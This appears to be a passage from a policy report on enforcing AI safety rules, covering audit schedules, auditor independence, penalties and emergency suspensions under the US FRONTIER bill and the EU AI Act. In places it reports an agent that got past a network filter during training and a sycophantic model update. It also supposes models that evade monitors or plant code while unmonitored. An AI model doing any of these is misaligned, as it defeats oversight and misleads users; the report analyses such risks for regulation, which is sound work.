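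Otherwise the government can mostly just require more documentation. It could order a new assessment to check the repair. The IVO would have to report that the developer's earlier statement was no longer accurate, and the developer would have another seven days to reply. Stronger action, through an emergency order, requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but raised this problem the day the sponsors introduced it. Fathom asked for tools to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

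A short amendment would help by requiring the developer to complete each recommended repair by a date the IVO accepts, or to show that another measure works as well. It would also add this duty to the penalty list. Developers should have the second option because an IVO can be wrong about the best repair. If the developer and the IVO disagreed, the Under Secretary could decide.

The penalty list also seems to contain a drafting error that would affect old lapses. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which imposes no duty on developers. It omits the next subsection, which requires developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. As written, a very large developer could discard the evidence behind an old assessment without violating any provision on the list.

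The bill does not reduce penalties for self-reporting and sets no limitation period of its own. A developer that finds and reports a lapse between audits faces the same maximum fine as one that waits for the auditor to find it, except that waiting adds days of violation. The added days give the developer some reason to report, but a weak one if it expects the auditor to miss the lapse.

### Criticism and prospects

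Most of the public criticism has concerned state law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill's June draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, 2026). The sponsors then narrowed that part of the bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had objected to the draft. The group came to support the July version, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the "strong auditing provisions" but still wanted changes.

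The July text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. The ban has no delayed start, but the federal duty to follow a framework begins a year after enactment. During that year, a large developer could argue that no law bound it to its framework and that California could no longer penalize an earlier breach of SB 53. The state might reply that an existing duty is not a "new" obligation. Legislators could avoid the dispute by letting states finish cases about conduct that predates the federal duties.

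The bill had six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would require developers to make repairs.

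Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan called this approach "floor preemption" in a 19 November summary. Floor preemption raises the question of who decides which law is stricter. Illinois's audit requirement might survive such a test, while California's law, which requires no audits, might be preempted.

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one if it doesn't pass before early January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but warns that divided government makes the timing uncertain. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that two panelists, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate, doubted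 that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

### Fixed dates and surprise visits

Any audit law has to specify whether developers will know the audit date in advance. Suppose a developer saves $300,000 a month by leaving a promised monitor switched off, and an inspector who visits once a year can see only whether it is on that day. If the developer knows the date, it can run the monitor for that month and save $3.3 million over the other eleven. No fine would deter it, because the inspector would never find the monitor off. If there is instead a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month, a $3.6 million fine makes the expected penalty $300,000 a month, which cancels the gain.

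The chance of another visit has to stay the same after each visit. If the authority makes exactly one surprise visit per calendar year and it comes in February, the developer knows there won't be another before January.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out when a regulator should inspect at random and when it should inspect on a fixed schedule. In their model, a firm's quality changes over time with its effort, and the firm cares about its reputation, which depends on what inspections reveal. The regulator should inspect at random with a constant probability if it mainly wants to make the firm work hard, and at fixed intervals if it mainly needs up-to-date information. When both matter, the best policy can combine the two methods. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a set time, then may inspect on a known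 date, and if it doesn't, inspects at random after that.

That model assumes that an inspection reveals the firm's true quality, which AI audits often won't do. Its conclusions still apply to a regulator that needs regular information about fast-changing AI models and wants developers to follow their frameworks between audits.

A published monitoring schedule may lead people to behave better on the days they are checked. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors measured particle pollution only once every six days, on published dates. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to compare air quality on those days with the days between. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the difference was larger when an area was in danger of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days. The average effect is small, but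 it suggests that people adjusted their behavior to the schedule even though cutting pollution for a day takes some coordination. An AI developer could switch on a monitor for a scheduled audit with much less effort.

The pollution monitors recorded only the air on the day they ran, but an AI auditor can read a year of logs. If the logs are complete and the auditor reads them, a developer gains little from tidying up just before a scheduled audit. Unannounced checks matter more for what logs don't capture, such as whether staff follow a review procedure or whether a test system has bypassed logging. A sensible schedule would combine these checks, done on live systems, with a yearly audit that covers the whole period since the last one. The FRONTIER bill would allow this, because the IVO chooses its own dates within the six-month limit and the Under Secretary can order an assessment at any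 time, but it doesn't require unannounced checks.

Random visits also take inspectors away from the places they most suspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reported an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves, and the paper estimated that chosen visits reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. There are only a handful of very large AI developers, so a regulator can visit all of them, but it still has to choose which models, tests and controls to examine. It should base most checks on its suspicions and choose a smaller share at random to find problems it hasn't thought to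 suspect.

### Closer checks on past violators

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, tried to explain why American companies mostly obeyed pollution rules although inspectors visited rarely and fines were small. In his model, the regulator divides companies into two groups and inspects one more strictly. A company that breaks the rules moves into the strict group and can leave only after inspectors find it in compliance.

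Auditing a developer more often after a violation can make a low fine more effective. Suppose a developer saves $600,000 a year by neglecting a duty, the maximum fine is $1 million, and each audit has a 25% chance of finding the lapse. With one audit a year, the expected fine is $250,000, so neglect is profitable. With four, the chance that at least one finds the lapse rises to 68% and the expected fine to about $684,000, so compliance is cheaper. The developer also has a reason to comply if doing so can return it to yearly audits, since neglect would then be worth $350,000 a year.

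That last incentive has a drawback, since the reward for good behaviour is another chance to break the rule. Harrington's companies may comply under strict inspection and then relapse. To prevent this, the authority can make developers pay for the extra audits. If three additional audits a year cost $500,000 each and the strict schedule lasts two years, a developer that is caught pays $3 million on top of the $1 million fine. At a 25% chance of detection, a developer that breaks the rule has an expected loss of $1 million, so it does better to comply from the start.

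Tying penalties to audit schedules suits states such as California and New York, where low caps weaken fines, but they would need a law that lets them order audits. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Under Secretary could place a past violator on a stricter schedule by ordering repeated assessments. The rules should also set a condition for leaving that schedule. Two consecutive clean audits would be reasonable, provided that they cover the duty the developer broke and that it hasn't replaced the system concerned in the meantime.

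### Who chooses and pays the auditor

More frequent audits achieve little if auditors overlook lapses to please their clients. The best evidence comes from an earlier experiment in Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. The state required certain plants to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a sample of 473 plants, the researchers left that system in place for about half. For the rest they made several changes at once:

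- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the authority to see real figures. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come only from hiring more honest auditors.

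The effect on detection could be very large. If auditors report 7 of every 59 violations, each audit catches about 12% of them. By the formula given earlier for yearly audits, it would take about eight years for an auditor to report a lasting lapse. If new rules removed 80% of the misses, each audit would catch about 82%, and the delay would fall to under nine months. These figures only illustrate the scale, since nobody has measured how often AI auditors miss or hide lapses.

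The FRONTIER bill bars the yearly auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and from accepting a fee that depends on the result. It also requires rules on conflicts of interest among IVOs. But the developer would still choose and pay both the auditor and the IVO, as the plants chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old system. Even without a fee tied to the result, an auditor could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator at the panel Keith covered, said his state was considering how to deal with the same conflict.

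An AI authority could collect a fee from each developer, pay auditors from the common fund and assign them itself. It could also have a second team repeat a fifth of the checks. The FRONTIER bill allows for such repeat checks by letting the Under Secretary order assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

Assignment would be harder than in Gujarat. If only two or three organisations have the skills to assess a frontier model, choosing among them at random changes little, and a new auditor may spend months learning a developer's systems. The authority could assign an auditor for three years and then rotate it, so that the auditor has time to learn the systems but no reason to please the developer to win a renewal. Repeated checks would also be less decisive, because two careful experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, whereas two instruments should give similar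 readings for the same chimney. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said at the panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures. Repeated checks would best start with questions of fact, such as whether a monitor covered every test in March.

### What an auditor risks by missing a lapse

The FRONTIER bill holds IVOs to account mainly through their licences. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if, among other reasons, the IVO loses its independence, uses obsolete methods, or departs from its approved plan in a way that materially harms its work. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if a model the IVO verified turns out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out.

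This gives IVOs a strong reason to write problems down. It may also lead them to recommend every repair they can think of, so that if something goes wrong, they will have already recommended a relevant repair. The developer would have to answer a long list within 14 days and might overlook the most important item.

The exception works badly for an IVO that discovers its own mistake. Suppose it cleared a developer's monitoring in January and realises in April that it had overlooked a fault. It must send a supplemental report within seven days. If the developer then repairs the fault at once, the IVO can't blame the failure on the developer's inaction, and the cause was a deficiency in its own assessment. On a literal reading of the bill, an honest IVO would lose its licence for correcting the record. Auditors need something like the self-report credit for developers. An IVO that corrects its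 own finding before anyone else does could then keep its licence by repeating the work at its own expense.

Revocation is also so severe that officials may hesitate to use it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, and only four large firms remained to audit the biggest companies. If there were three IVOs, revoking one licence would leave only two. Smaller sanctions would be more credible. The Under Secretary could make an IVO return its fee, bar it from taking new clients for a year, or publish the finding it got wrong.

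The bill would leave victims little recourse, because it makes licensed IVOs immune from claims for losses that result from a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO would owe nothing for a cyberattack that did $2 billion of property damage, and neither would a dishonest one unless someone was killed or seriously injured. Victims could sue a yearly auditor for a similar mistake, because the immunity does not extend to auditors, who need no licence.

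The argument for immunity is that nobody would do an IVO's work without it, because a small organisation couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe and insurers would struggle to set a premium. These problems support a limit on liability more than complete protection. Legislators could make an IVO liable for gross negligence up to ten times its yearly fee from the developer concerned. The IVO could then lose money in court, and an insurer could price the risk.

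Repeated checks may do more than harsher sanctions to make an IVO careful. Suppose an IVO could spend an extra $1 million a year to cut its chance of missing a serious lapse from 20% to 10%, and losing its licence over a missed lapse would cost it $30 million. If one in four missed lapses comes to light, the extra care saves the IVO $750,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If repeated checks expose half of them, the average saving rises to $1.5 million, which is more than the extra care costs.

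### Other ways to arrange the checks

California considered yearly audits and then dropped them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes July 2025 amendments that would have required outside audits of developers' compliance with their safety protocols, starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit clause, so the state has to learn of framework violations from whistleblowers, outsiders or the developers themselves. If those sources reveal one lapse in twenty, a $1 million cap deters only lapses worth less than $50,000 to the developer.

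At the other extreme, an authority or auditor can watch some controls continuously. Gomez and colleagues list continuous auditing as one of four options for a developer's internal auditors, alongside yearly audits, half-yearly or quarterly audits, and reviews as needed. Each day, a developer could send its auditor the share of high-risk tests that had monitoring switched on. In the earlier example, that share would have dropped on 2 March, and somebody could have asked about it the next day instead of on 11 May.

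Continuous checks work best for controls that a simple number can describe, but they give developers a reason to focus on that number. For example, a developer could keep monitoring on for every test and never read the alerts. A constant stream of data also creates a legal risk for the authority, since a developer may claim it already disclosed a lapse because the evidence was somewhere in the data. The law should specify that raw data does not count as an incident report or a request for credit.

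Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and have continuing access to its staff and systems. They could examine models that the developer uses internally but hasn't yet released. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it limits how long each can stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

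Inspectors stationed permanently at a site can still miss a fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant, but neither they nor the company had understood the signs of it.

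Embedded evaluators would make it easier to establish when a developer knew about a violation, because the developer should be treated as knowing from the day an evaluator warns it in writing. An evaluator's silence should not count as approval, however, and the authority's time limit for bringing a case should not start just because an evaluator had access to the evidence. If it did, a developer could benefit from hiding an important file among thousands of harmless ones.

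### When a finding expires

An audit finding describes the systems as the auditor examined them, so it should lose its legal effect once those systems have changed enough. The FRONTIER bill relies on the IVO to notice when an earlier finding no longer holds. A law could instead make findings expire automatically, on a set date or when a specified change occurs. Gomez and colleagues rank findings by how quickly they go out of date, which supports setting different expiry periods for different kinds of finding. The periods below are one possibility.

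| Subject of the finding | Longest life | What ends it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| A model's behaviour and safeguards | 4 months | A substantial modification, or a new way around the safeguards |
| Monitoring, logging and access controls | 1 year | A major change to the system, or evidence that it failed |
| Who may approve or stop a release | 2 years | A reorganisation that moves that authority |

The authority should compare each update with the last version the auditor examined, as suggested earlier for substantial modifications, and only the findings that the update affects should expire. For example, a new model that runs behind the same access controls doesn't require another audit of those controls.

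Letting findings about models expire automatically would be expensive. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of a model's behaviour as the most expensive kind and the most likely to delay a release, because they need scarce specialists and may require repeated tests. If every expiry forced a new audit, developers might delay useful updates, including repairs to safeguards. The law could let developers release an urgent safety repair immediately, while the old finding stays in force for 14 days so the auditor can test the change.

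When a finding expires, the developer could lose whatever protection it gave but still be allowed to run the model. The developer could then decide whether a new audit was worth its price, and would have more reason to buy one for a model it considered risky.

### What a clean audit should protect

The FRONTIER bill doesn't specify how a clean audit affects a later penalty. If a clean audit gave complete protection, developers would seek out lenient auditors and stop looking for their own lapses. If it gave no protection, they would have less reason to show an auditor anything beyond what the law requires.

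Under US tax law, relying on a professional adviser can excuse a taxpayer from a penalty, but not from the tax itself. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court held that the adviser must be competent, and that the taxpayer must have supplied the necessary and accurate information and relied on the advice in good faith. Similarly, a developer that gave a competent auditor everything relevant and believed the result should still repay what it gained from a lapse, but pay a smaller penalty on top.

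The protection a developer gets from relying on an audit finding should cover only what the auditor tested. A developer has some excuse for missing a monitoring gap that the auditor also missed if the auditor confirmed that monitoring covered every high-risk test, but not if the auditor only read the monitoring policy. The protection should also end as soon as anyone responsible for safety at the developer has reason to doubt the finding.

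Under the two daily rates suggested earlier, the fine in the monitoring example came to $50.3 million, with the higher rate of $500,000 a day starting on 16 March. Suppose an auditor tested the monitoring on 15 April and wrongly passed it. The lower rate of $20,000 a day would then apply again until the engineer noticed the failure on 11 May. Those 26 days would add $520,000 to the fine instead of $13 million, reducing the total to about $37.8 million. The developer would still pay the higher rate for the month before the audit, when it had failed to read its own logs, and for the 44 days after its engineer noticed.

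A clean audit should not protect a developer from:

- a penalty for reporting an incident late;
- a penalty for a lapse it knew about or hid from the auditor;
- an order to repair the fault;
- claims by people the lapse injured.

A passed audit should not excuse an exaggerated public statement. A company that announces it has "passed an independent safety audit" may have passed only a check of its release procedure eight months earlier, and may have released two models since. Developers that advertise an audit should have to state what the auditor examined, which model versions it covered and when the finding expires. If they leave that out, the authority could treat the announcement as a misleading statement about safety.

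## Remedies other than fines

A fine does not by itself fix what went wrong. After the developer in the monitoring example has paid, an organisation may still not know that one of the developer's unmonitored models broke into its systems, and a newer model may have the same fault. An authority that learns of a lapse late has to find out what is still wrong and choose an order that fixes it.

### Matching the remedy to the damage

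The table starts with remedies that cost a developer little. Those further down restrict its business or put part of it under outside control.

| Remedy | What it repairs | Main weakness when the lapse is old |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to affected parties | Outsiders' ignorance of an intrusion or exposure | They may no longer have the logs they need to check it |
| Restored safeguards | A control that stopped working | Nothing that happened in the meantime is undone |
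| Re-evaluation of every later version | Doubt about which models share the fault | The developer may not have kept the old versions |
| Return to an earlier version | A fault that arrived with an update | The last sound version may be several releases old |
| Restriction or suspension | Danger that continues during the repair | Users lose a service, and developers have more reason to hide lapses |
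| Withdrawal | A danger the developer cannot repair | The developer may have retired the model already |
| Deletion | A danger, or an unlawful gain, that remains in the model's weights | Investigators lose evidence |
| Court-supervised monitor | A developer's unreliable promises | Courts take months to appoint one, and the work is expensive |

Remedies should include notice to the affected organisation in almost every case, because only that organisation can replace its passwords and search its own records. Restoring a safeguard is just as uncontroversial, but it doesn't show whether the models the developer built or tested during the lapse are sound.

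To find which versions have the fault, the developer should test every version still in use, starting with those that have the widest access to outside tools. Testing retired versions is useful mainly for establishing when the fault began and who was exposed to it. If the latest of twelve versions has the fault, the developer can test one from the middle of the series and keep halving the range. This will find the first faulty version in at most four tests, provided the fault never disappeared and came back.

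### When the faulty model is already gone

An order to withdraw a model does not protect users if the developer has moved them to a successor with the same fault. An updated model can inherit faults because it starts from the old one's weights, and a new model can learn them from the old one's answers, which developers often use as training data. Even unrelated models can share a fault if the developer tests them all with the same broken monitor.

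Filtering the training data may not be enough to stop one model from passing harmful tendencies to another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, but mainly when both models came from the same base model, as successive versions from one developer often do.

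The order should therefore describe the fault, and its scope should depend on where the fault lies. If the fault is in a model's weights or answers, the order should cover every model derived from them. If it is in a company system, the order should bind the developer whatever models it runs. In the monitoring example, the authority could bar all tests with outside tools that the monitor does not cover, and that order would work equally well after later releases.

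Authorities often have longer to order a fault repaired than to penalise it. The US five-year limit discussed earlier applies to fines, penalties and forfeitures, so it generally does not stop a court from ordering a developer to end a continuing danger. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows five years for a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice. The regulation sets no such limit on requests for corrective measures.

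### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER bill

The July text of the FRONTIER bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. As in the state laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary would have to give the facts and main reasons for the finding in writing. A technical assessment would have to apply any relevant test methods that the Secretary has published.

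A finding takes time, so the Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice, a hearing and a chance to cure the problem before the order takes effect. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing and promptly offer the chance to cure afterwards.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
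| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary could lose the power to suspend a model by missing one of these deadlines. A provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, so an order that the Secretary upholds on day 20 ends on day 27. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and can't issue another provisional order unless the facts change. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

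At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. But courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final one, unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. A developer could lose the use of its main model for up to 45 days without a judge examining the evidence, and if the Secretary let the order lapse, a judge might never examine it. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but filing suit would not pause the order.

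Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order would cover any model made by changing the named model's weights, for instance by further training, compression or merging with another model. It would also cover models developed after the order is served that learn in substantial part from the named model's outputs, weights or internal workings. The order would bind affiliates and successor companies too.

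This still leaves gaps when a fault is discovered late. The order doesn't cover a successor that was trained on the faulty model's answers before the order was issued, and such a successor often exists by the time anyone discovers the fault. It also doesn't cover a model built from scratch but tested with the same broken monitor. The Secretary would have to name both models for the order to cover them.

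The same clause also covers a model that the developer has repaired by further training, because the repaired model is a modification of the suspended one. The bill would let the Secretary base a restriction on whether specified safeguards are present, and a well-written order would use this to exempt any version that passes a named test. Every order must also give the conditions for lifting it and, if a repair could remove the risk, describe that repair. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift the order.

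A developer that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million a day, ten times the bill's ordinary daily maximum. Defying a provisional order for its full 45 days could cost $450 million. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to a different department. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm, and developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. That duty would be a useful addition, because a suspension works only if the developer can carry it out. The two emergency powers would clash, however, because the FRONTIER bill makes its own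 procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure.

### Lapses already repaired

The Secretary has no basis for an emergency order once a developer has fully repaired a lapse and no danger remains. The Secretary must rescind an existing order if lifting it would leave no imminent catastrophic risk. In the monitoring example, the Secretary could have issued one only between the report on 10 June and the repair on 24 June, and only if the unmonitored tests threatened catastrophic harm.

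However, switching a monitor back on doesn't fix whatever went wrong while it was off. In 114 days without monitoring, a model might have planted code in an outside system or learned during training how to avoid the monitor. The Secretary could base a finding on that present danger and cite the lapse as evidence of it. Repeated failed repairs could also give the Secretary reason to doubt the latest repair, but they would not prove that a catastrophe was near.

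*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" depends on catastrophic risk. That somewhat overstates the problem, because the daily fines for late paperwork do not require a catastrophe, and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction to enforce duties connected with IVO assessments. The criticism is fair when applied to the emergency power, since an intrusion like the one at the Medicare statistics portal would fall far below its threshold.

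A high threshold makes sense for an order that takes effect before a judge has seen it. For serious faults below that threshold, legislators could add a repair order that takes effect only after a court approves it. The authority would have to show that the fault still exists somewhere in the developer's models or systems, but would not have to predict a catastrophe.

### The EU's power to restrict or recall a model

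The European Commission needs no imminent catastrophe. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that it has been able to use its corrective powers since 2 August 2026. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce a risk, if a formal evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
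- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Articles 53 and 54 mainly concern documentation, copyright and the representatives of foreign providers. The duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents are in Article 55, which the list omits. So if a provider has hidden an incident, the Commission can't use the first heading to request compliance with the reporting duty. It would have to carry out an evaluation or go straight to restricting the model. The text attaches no specific condition to a recall, although it is the most drastic measure. A court would probably still require the Commission to show that a milder measure would not be enough.

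The Commission can also act before it opens a case that might lead to a fine. Under its July regulation, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if an infringement seems likely at first sight and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. The regulation sets no expiry date for these measures, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER bill lasts at most 45 days.

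Negotiated commitments may be more useful for an old lapse. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding. They could be worded to cover all the provider's later models. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or if the decision to close the case was based on misleading information. This power helps when a developer blames an incident on a contractor's error and evidence of a wider fault later turns up in its logs.

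Withdrawal and recall are weak remedies for a model the provider has already retired. They are also hard to apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because the text refers to making models available on the market. If the provider has published the weights, a recall cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

### The FTC's orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has issued orders that apply even after a product has shut down. It accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo app called Ever, of turning on face recognition for most users without asking and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. According to IAPP's *FTC, developer reach settlement on facial recognition use* (2021), Everalbum had shut down in August 2020, five months before news of the settlement. The FTC still required it to delete the models and algorithms it had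 built from users' photos. The order covers any model "developed in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information (Washington Legal Foundation, 2021), so renaming or updating such a model would not exempt it.

The Foundation thought this was the first order of its kind, but a review on the legal site Jotwell traces the remedy to a 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2022, a court approved a settlement in which WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The FTC also required the company to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that nobody had identified such an algorithm. The company still had to swear under penalty of perjury that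 it had deleted any that existed.

The settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to an AI safety case, because the FTC complained about how the company tested and monitored a system. Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC accused it of failing to check the system's accuracy before or after installing it. Under the 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, tell outside companies to do the same, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The ban still served a purpose, because nothing else would have prevented the company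 from starting again.

These cases are limited as precedents. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that fought the case. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that the Everalbum complaint made no claim based on how the company had developed its models. The orders also rest on the idea that a company should not keep what it built from data it had no right to use. Most safety lapses don't involve such data. For example, skipping a promised evaluation doesn't change a model's weights.

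Deletion can also be out of proportion to the offence. Wilf-Townsend's *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024) argues that it often would be, and gives *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. Deleting a frontier model could destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing work because of a fault that a month of further training might fix. It might also do little to change the developer's conduct. Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) lists a mismatch between harm and remedy, and little impact on the wrongdoer, among the limits of deletion.

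Ordering a developer to delete a model makes more sense if a dangerous ability remains in the weights, repeated attempts to remove it have failed and someone might steal the model. Even then, a court should first place a sealed copy with an independent custodian. Otherwise, deletion would destroy evidence that investigators need to determine when the lapse occurred and to test the model's successors.

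### Returning to an earlier version

Developers can sometimes undo a bad update within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. About three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which was still recent and had no known serious faults.

A lapse found late is harder to reverse. A fault that goes undetected for 18 months may be five major releases old. The last version without it would lack every security fix made since then, and attackers would have had a year and a half to find its weaknesses. The developer could restore the old weights and keep the fixes that are in separate filters and monitors, but it would have to test the combination, because a filter built for one model may work less well with another.

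An authority should order a return to an older version only if the developer can show that the older version lacks the fault and has no worse one. When the fault is in a single feature, switching off that feature is usually safer. If a model misuses outside tools, for example, the developer can disable those tools and let people keep using the model to write and answer questions.

Users may also depend on the version the authority wants to remove. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many customers objected that it restored the older model for paying users within days. Those customers mostly missed a familiar product, but a hospital or software company that has built a model into its work could face operational failures. The FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary limit an order to particular users or purposes, so a hospital could keep a supervised service while the public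 lost access. The authority should also give these customers time to switch, unless the danger is immediate.

### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Developers halted some of their own work several times in 2026 without an order from any authority. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes this pause, which lasted several weeks. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and a longer hold, until 28 August, on the company's largest planned training run.

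On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

These halts applied to activities rather than to named products, which supports writing orders the same way. The shorter halts would have fit within a 45-day provisional order. But the developers chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to restart. The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Nobody has shown that the same fault caused both pauses, but an outside check before the restart would have given the public more reason to trust it. A regulator could accept a voluntary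 pause in place of an order if the developer made a written commitment specifying what it had stopped and which tests it would pass before resuming.

The pauses are weaker evidence about the cost of suspending a released model. They mainly affected training and testing, so customers could generally keep using the models they already had. A company can also time its own pause to suit its release plans, which an official order would not allow.

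### Suspensions and the incentive to report

A suspension can cost a developer more than a fine and give it a strong reason to stay silent. In the early-release example, the full fine was $80 million and the chance of detection 25%. Suppose that either a report or an outside discovery would now also lead to a 45-day suspension, which costs the developer $2 million a day. A developer that stays silent expects to lose

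0.25 × ($80 million + $90 million) = $42.5 million.

A company that reports a violation loses $90 million to the suspension even if the authority waives the whole fine. The authority would have to raise the full fine above $270 million to make reporting cheaper than not reporting.

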